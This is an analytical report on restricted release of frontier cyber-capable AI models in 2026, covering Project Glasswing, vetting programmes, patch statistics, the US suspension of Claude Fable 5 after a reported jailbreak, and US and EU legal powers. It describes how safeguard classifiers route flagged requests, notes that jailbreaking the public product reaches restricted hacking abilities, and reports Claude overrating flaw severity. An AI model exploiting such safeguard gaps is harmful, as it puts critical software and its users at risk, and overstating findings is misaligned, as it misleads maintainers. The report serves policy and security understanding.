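OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce disinformation and spam, so in February it published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. Larger versions followed in May and August. A few research groups studied the full model before OpenAI published it in November. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

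OpenAI could not reverse any of those steps because it was publishing the weights. Early users also had little to fix, since the risk was disinformation. The delay mostly gave people time to look for problems.

In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed an alternative called structured access. The developer keeps the model closed and controls what each user can do with it, so the developer can give different users different capabilities and withdraw them later. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 this way since 2020, and its current programme and Anthropic's both use structured access.

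### Claude Mythos Preview and its first users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, without releasing it to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, called the model "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic had not trained it for that work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. In about a month of testing, the model found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other common software, including one that had gone unnoticed in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

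Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack) and join these into a complete attack. The UK AI Security Institute's first tests were somewhat less alarming. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model outdid its predecessors but could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. By late May, however, it had become the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

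The first users of Claude Mythos were the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Willison (2026), an independent developer, argued in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the restriction was justified, partly because other models would soon catch up.

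On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice. A successful attack on any of the new members' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were in industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which roughly indicates how long it thought the head start would last.

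### One model, two products

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, but it went ahead with one later that month. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Anthropic had split one underlying model into two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and when its safeguards flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

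Either the safeguards improved very quickly or Anthropic settled for weaker ones than it had seemed to want. Anthropic responded that it had tested Fable 5 internally and with outside attackers, and had deliberately set the safeguards to block too much at first.

The split changes what the developer has to defend. An outsider needed somebody's login or the weights to use Mythos Preview. Anybody can open a Fable account, and then only the safeguards keep that customer from using abilities meant for vetted users. A good enough jailbreak of Fable therefore gives access to Mythos's abilities. This is why a single reported jailbreak mattered so much in June, when the US government temporarily suspended access to both models.

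In August Anthropic began giving more defenders the benefit of Mythos without giving them direct access to the model. Its Claude Security product started using Mythos 5 to scan customers' code, and other security companies started building the model into their own tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that a user of a partner's tool gets a suggested patch or an alert and can't ask the model to write an exploit. This is a sensible middle stage. It suits people who want their code fixed, but is little use to a professional tester who needs to show that an attack works.

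The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November and are again the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes much the same arrangement as in June, in which flagged requests go to weaker models and legitimate users can apply for looser safeguards. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2 and less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

Restricting one model would no longer be enough, because cheaper models have caught up with it. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reports that on a test of rediscovering known flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and the cheaper, generally available Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Anthropic now vets people for access to the capabilities they want across several models at once.

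### How Anthropic checks applicants

Anthropic could pick Project Glasswing's members individually because there were few of them. Security teams that want fewer restrictions now apply to a standing scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The scheme has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
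| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic requires an individual to show a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. It does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. An organisation must give its registration details and describe its security work. For the two higher tiers, the organisation must also attest that it uses strong login protection, limits the tools to devices it controls and runs background checks.

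Higher tiers require stronger evidence of purpose. A company's in-house attack team must show that it has an established security programme and that someone with authority approves each test, and must provide some evidence of skill, such as certificates or published research. An independent testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as a recent public credit for finding a flaw. The alternative route requires at least a year in business, so a two-person firm that started this spring and has no such credential would fail, though it could still get Defense Access.

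None of this can establish what a customer will do later, so the scheme also relies on monitoring. Members generally have to let Anthropic keep their data, though some organisations are exempt. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access. Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Members may work on their own systems and look for flaws independently, for example in bug bounties, but they need separate approval to do security work for clients.

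Life scientists apply through a different programme. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 invites applications but gives no criteria, so biologists know much less than security testers about what the company will ask. Choosing members is also harder in biology, because no vendor can fix what the capability threatens.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started with a wider group. In February, its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that loosened restrictions for people who verified their identity. It explained that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from the program's owner or from someone about to attack it. The wording is the same, so the provider needs to know something about the person asking. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams,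 with a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work. OpenAI called its principle "democratized access".

OpenAI became more restrictive with its next major model, Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability in its safety framework. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. In one test on recently disclosed flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported.

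OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model to the public with its most dangerous abilities blocked. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that ordinary users could have the model review code for security but not write exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue was to follow for other defenders.

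The two companies began with opposite approaches to release and now have similar ones. Anthropic first withheld an entire model, including its harmless uses, and later released most of it. OpenAI released most of Astra from the start, an approach that relies on the safeguards working. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Classifiers or staff watching for suspicious accounts would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve, that got past the model's own refusals.

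### Did the first users repair anything?

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws after about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22. Cloudflare, which carries a good deal of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its main systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

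The public does not know how many of the 10,000 they have fixed. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox are an encouraging sign, as is a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with more than five times its usual number of patches. But a partner can fix its own software without announcing it, and outsiders have no list to check.

The record is much better for open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes the totals. The earlier figures come from the May progress report and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The later figures come from Anthropic's (2026) November update of the dashboard.

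| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. The November total is under 2% of all candidate flaws, though many candidates have never been checked and some will turn out not to be flaws.

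In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic keeps the details of unrepaired flaws secret, but it offers a partial check. For each finding it intends to report, it publishes a hash, a short code that is calculated from the full description but reveals nothing about the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This shows that Anthropic had written up the finding by the time the hash appeared, though not that the flaw was real or important.

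### VulnCheck's review of the public ledger

The most critical account of these figures is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixed flaws at the start of November, only 15 more than in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) broke down the other entries in the ledger, Anthropic's list of hashes. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked fixed, 193 had yet to be reported, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

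The figure of 217 is accurate but undercounts repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of numbers, points out that VulnCheck used only the ledger entries marked "fixed". Anthropic's total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The slowdown since September also looks different on Anthropic's measure. VulnCheck's earlier review, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), recorded 421 patches on the dashboard at that time, so the increase by November was 208, not 15.

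VulnCheck also seems to misread the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck's worry is still reasonable, since Garrity's September review found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

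Other criticisms are stronger. Anthropic advertises that 94.2% of findings are genuine, but this figure covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside security firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also overstates severity. Among findings that both had rated in September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

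Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited, and it takes this as evidence that the danger was overstated. The low count could equally mean that the programme is working, because a flaw that maintainers fix before attackers learn of it will never show up as exploited.

### Why repair is slower than discovery

A model can find a suspected flaw in minutes, but people have to confirm it, check that nobody has fixed it already and write a patch that doesn't break anything else. Users still have to install the patch, and none of these totals measure installation.

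Anthropic says human checking is the bottleneck. It hired six security firms for this work but still has not had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design patches. Patches for serious flaws took two weeks on average.

Anthropic has responded by sending more reports unchecked to maintainers who agree to it. In October it launched a scanner that open-source projects can request, and the projects sort through the results themselves. Of the 5,087 reports on the November dashboard, 3,225 had gone straight to maintainers without an outside review. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the work of checking reports to maintainers, who are often unpaid.

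Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast range of devices, says he spent hours in May on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. Only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Anthropic later sent him another 45 reports. Of the 34 published by November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Curl is unusually well examined, so other projects may get better results. Even so, dismissing false alarms leaves maintainers less time for patching.

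Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November from the reports of all Anthropic's models. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to change their own code directly, without going through disclosure to volunteers. If so, who gets a model first matters more than how strong the model is. The best candidates would then be organisations with both the code and the staff to fix it, while open-source projects need help with repairs more than they need further reports of flaws.

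Anthropic appears to have drawn a similar conclusion. In August it committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, partly for patching. The Next Web objected that credits can't replace maintainers, because a project needs people before it can use the credits.

### Unauthorised users on the first day

Vetting members does not guarantee that only members get access. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed a report that a small group from a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview the day it was announced and had used it regularly since, though apparently not for security work. SiliconANGLE (2026) added that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the report.

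One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and this helped the group get in, according to Fortune (2026). The group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch. Anthropic was investigating and said the report concerned a system run by one of its suppliers.

No known attack came of this, and nobody has suggested that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off. But the incident shows a weakness in how Anthropic thought about membership in April. Outsiders could gain access through an approved organisation's employees or through Anthropic's own contractors. The current verification programme's limits on users and devices reduce the risk from employees, but they do little about the risk from contractors, and this group got in through Anthropic's supplier.

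### Who is left out, and who profits

Choosing organisations whose failure would hurt the most people favours large companies. A small software firm may be just as exposed, with fewer staff to defend it, and Microsoft's early access does not help that firm's customers. Individual researchers, who have found many important flaws, can apply only for the lowest tier. Mosk found that independent researchers shifted away from the Glasswing firms' code, which suggests that the restriction also changes what people without access choose to work on.

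Anthropic agrees that the group is too small. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and has presented Glasswing as a first step. In the meantime, it gives qualifying security teams the scanning tools that Glasswing's partners used, and points out that its public models can find many flaws. This is a fair answer for routine work but a weaker one for flaws that only the restricted model can find, because attackers who get a comparable model will be able to use those flaws against everyone.

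Foreign governments have a different concern, which is that an American company decides when their banks and power grids may use its best model to defend themselves. The June expansion partly addressed this. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) noted reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. The Next Web wrote that Europe's access "took a standoff to arrange", but did not describe the dispute. Anthropic promised to extend the programme to more countries, but it reviews every application for its top tier with the US government. A European grid operator that wanted to test its own systems through that tier would therefore need the cooperation of both.

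Companies also have commercial reasons to restrict access. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared Anthropic's launch with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and described both as having "elements of a publicity stunt". While a company has the best model, it can gain attention by withholding it and lose little. When Astra's restrictions were announced, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue. Fable 5's safeguards also diverted requests that looked like attempts at distillation, which Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to stop.

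Commercial pressure can also push a company to widen access too soon. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported in September that both companies were preparing to go public. That week Anthropic, whose customers had complained about refusals, announced updated models with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Customers would notice the same improvement whether it came from better classifiers that let through nothing more dangerous or from a decision to accept more risk.

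## When can a government restrict a model or a finding?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who gets their restricted models, but a government can overrule them. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Congress has never passed a law that lets the government approve or recall AI models, so officials used export law, which exists mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign rivals.

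### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical information need an export licence. Someone who deliberately breaks its rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Information can count as exported without crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. The rule matters a great deal to AI developers because many of their researchers are foreign.

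BIS normally publishes a list of what it controls, but it can also write privately to one company and require a licence for something that isn't on the list. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that BIS has fairly regularly used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. BIS often follows such a letter with a public rule.

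US export regulations exempt published information and software. The Bureau of Industry and Security could try to stop a developer from sending an unpublished training method to a laboratory abroad, but it has little power to restrict a jailbreak already posted online or weights that anyone may download. The Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May.

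Since then BIS has paid more attention to the computers that run models. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes a rule of November 19, 2026 that requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a large data centre serving companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule can slow a rival's attempt to rediscover a finding, but it doesn't restrict the finding itself.

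### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office lets defence agencies inspect applications that might affect national security. If an agency decides that publication would do harm, the office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year and the agency can renew it. An applicant who publishes anyway can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison, but one who obeys can claim compensation. More than 5,000 orders are in force.

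The patent system normally publishes the inventions it protects, but a secrecy order prevents this. If a laboratory tried to patent a dangerous training method, the government could bar it from disclosing the method to anyone, including its customers. But the order covers only an invention in a patent application, so it doesn't bind someone who makes the same discovery and never applies. Frontier developers seldom patent their training methods, and few people have any reason to patent a jailbreak.

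The orders can also apply to ordinary academic work. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device he had developed with public research money. His university protested, and the government lifted the order within weeks.

### Classification

The U.S. government can classify information that it owns, controls or has paid someone to produce. It generally cannot classify a discovery that a private laboratory makes with its own money. The main exception is information about nuclear weapon design, which is secret under the Atomic Energy Act from the moment it is created, even if a private person creates it.

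Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a similar law for AI research. Congress would have to pass it, since agencies have no such power now. Enforcement would also be awkward. Prosecuting someone for a leak can mean revealing more secrets in court, so officials often use internal discipline instead.

Classification can still affect a private developer that works with the government. If the NSA tests a model with a classified method, the results can be classified even though the model belongs to a company. The developer might learn something important about its own model that it cannot publish.

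### Free-speech objections

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But eight years later a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper printed much the same information.

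Mark and Scher conclude that a ban on publishing AI research would be a prior restraint of this kind. To defend it, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Working instructions for making a pathogen might meet that test, but a paper on a faster way to train models probably would not.

Computer code is harder to classify as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to publish an encryption program. A district court held that his source code, the version people write and read, was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. A different appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but allowed judges to consider what the code does.

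On this basis Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are numbers that nobody reads to learn what their author thinks. The counterargument is that a language model exists to produce language, so its function and its expression are hard to separate. No court has settled the matter. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could restrict the release of a model much more easily than it could stop a researcher from describing, in plain English, how to get past the model's safeguards.

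### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, the company had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected.

On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials. Its researchers had found prompts that led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests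 on its own initiative. An unnamed source had told Politico that the government asked for Amazon's opinion.

Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that they did not describe. Anthropic left the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the US.

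Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An American address or bank card does not prove citizenship, and a single foreign user could have put the company in breach of the order. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X that weekend. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks called the export order a reluctant step. He denied that it was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes.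 A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

The government may have had other evidence. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak, but Semafor could not say what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

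Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday. The company said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic wrote that if recalling a model over such a finding became the general standard, it would stop every developer from releasing anything new. The company had evidently seen a demonstration by then, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how serious the jailbreak was.

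Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic named, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the one exploit. If attackers could already get this help elsewhere, taking Fable away did little to stop them.

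Anthropic ran this test itself, and it had a stake in the result because it had hundreds of millions of users to win back. It didn't explain how much guidance the weaker models got, and a model can find a flaw far more easily when it has been told where to look. The test also covers only the results in Amazon's report, so it can't rule out that someone could have used the same technique to get something worse from Fable, which was much more capable than Haiku.

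Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was disproportionate, because the researchers had asked questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic had given Moussouris the report, but other security specialists reached a similar view. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter with nearly 150 signatories asking the government to lift the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories did not deny that Mythos-class models could find flaws and write working exploits. Their main point was that other models could too, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

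Stamos and Moussouris also worried that the episode could lead developers to expect punishment when their models find flaws. Developers might then train models not to look for them, which would hurt defenders while foreign attackers kept using other tools. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that laboratories might become less open with the government.

The administration has published nothing that would let outsiders check its account of the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, S&P Global (2026) reported. On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks minor. The government might still have reasoned that even a small weakness in the safeguards of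 a very capable model needed attention before anyone found a way to extend it. That reasoning would more easily justify demanding a quick repair than cutting off every user.

### The terms of return

Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington over the weekend of June 13. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

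By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Fable's classifiers already blocked some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic calls these requests a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only them. Anthropic placed Amazon's finding inside that margin. The new classifier widens the margin, so it interrupts more ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

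Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research.
- It will work towards a shared standard for the industry, including the severity scale for jailbreaks.

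Anthropic presented these as an extension of its existing work with the government, which may be accurate. But it announced them on the day the controls ended, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have noticed that officials could switch off its best product in an afternoon.

### Was using Fable an export?

The legal basis for the order was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyzes the Commerce letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It also did not explain what military-intelligence use the models served.

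A deemed export also requires someone to release technology or source code. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights. BIS has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. The government could reply that access amounts to release because a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But a skilled person can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs.

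Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's position plausible for the model's weights and some of its answers. The weights are technology, so BIS could stop Anthropic's foreign employees from handling them. Answers might also count as technology if they contained information needed to build controlled hacking tools. Neither theory easily supports a ban on all foreign use, since such a ban would have stopped even a French student from getting help with an essay. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted existing law went that far.

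The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing that access to a model is not a release of it. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. Anthropic could have sued too, but Congress has exempted most export decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency, and the models would probably have stayed offline during the case. Even an order of doubtful legality can therefore stay in effect for as long as the government needs it.

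### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to make such clashes unnecessary. The order created the clearinghouse for software flaws that became Gold Eagle, and its Section 3 deals with the models.

It first directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability and to set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".

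A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order therefore puts the government ahead of these partners as well as the public, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Under this timetable, the NSA could have had Mythos Preview for a month before the first Glasswing member saw it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed the government 90 days.

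The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. Anthropic picked the first Glasswing members itself, but under this arrangement officials help decide which banks, utilities and software companies get early access. The order contains no criteria for choosing them.

Section 3 ends with an assurance that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that the president could not have created such a requirement alone, because that would take a law from Congress. The assurance limits only what officials may do under Section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export law against Fable without contradicting the order. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so Anthropic could not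 have relied on the assurance to sue.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline. On August 4 the White House went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House planned to share the details only with participating companies and not to publish the document, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

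Open-weight models reportedly fall outside the review. クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a Japanese technology column, called the exclusion strange. Axios had reported only that officials discussed open models at the August meeting, with Nvidia staff present. If the exclusion is real, the government reviews models that a company can still switch off but not those that nobody can recall after release. The government would have less leverage over open-weight models anyway, because export law exempts published software.

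The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria for evaluating models, the names of the trusted partners or the reasons for any decision. Critics told Nolan (2026) that Washington might be quietly deciding which developers get a head start. A start-up not at the briefing would have to decide whether to join the scheme without knowing its rules.

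The government has a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Developers could train their models to score well on published questions, and the questions might reveal which attacks worry the NSA most. Neither reason explains hiding the deadlines, the confidentiality terms or the process for contesting a decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

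The public also lost a source of independent results. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Can a developer refuse?

OpenAI planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 in June. The government asked it to limit the release, so on June 26, two weeks after the Fable letter, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day. Google also gave the government early access to a model in July.

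No law required OpenAI to wait. But according to S&P Global, Kessler also told the House committee that BIS could restrict a model if its developer ignored the process set out in the order, and that companies now knew this. After Fable, developers had reason to take that possibility seriously.

Think tanks on both sides of American politics have called this licensing in all but name. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made the argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress (CAP), also makes it. CAP firmly opposes the administration, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It worries that secret rules allow favouritism. For instance,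 officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other.

The arrangement is in some respects harder on developers than a licence would be. An applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria, gets a decision by a fixed date and can appeal. OpenAI received a request from officials but had no public standard for judging when it had done enough. The government also has no reliable way to block a dangerous model if a developer is willing to challenge the export theory in court.

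In its June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The government could still act as quickly as it did with the Fable order, which would be valuable in a real emergency, but officials would have to show a judge their evidence soon afterwards.

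### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include extra duties for the most capable ones. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code.

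If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk, the European Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses, or denies the Commission access to the model, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

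| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export law, plus a voluntary framework | AI Act |
| Are the rules public? | The order is, but the framework is not | Yes |
| Main concern | Hacking ability and national security | Large-scale risks of several kinds, including biological ones |
| Before release | Up to 30 days' access, if the developer agrees | No general power to approve models |
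| After release | Private letter requiring an export licence | Evaluation, then an order to reduce the risk or withdraw the model |
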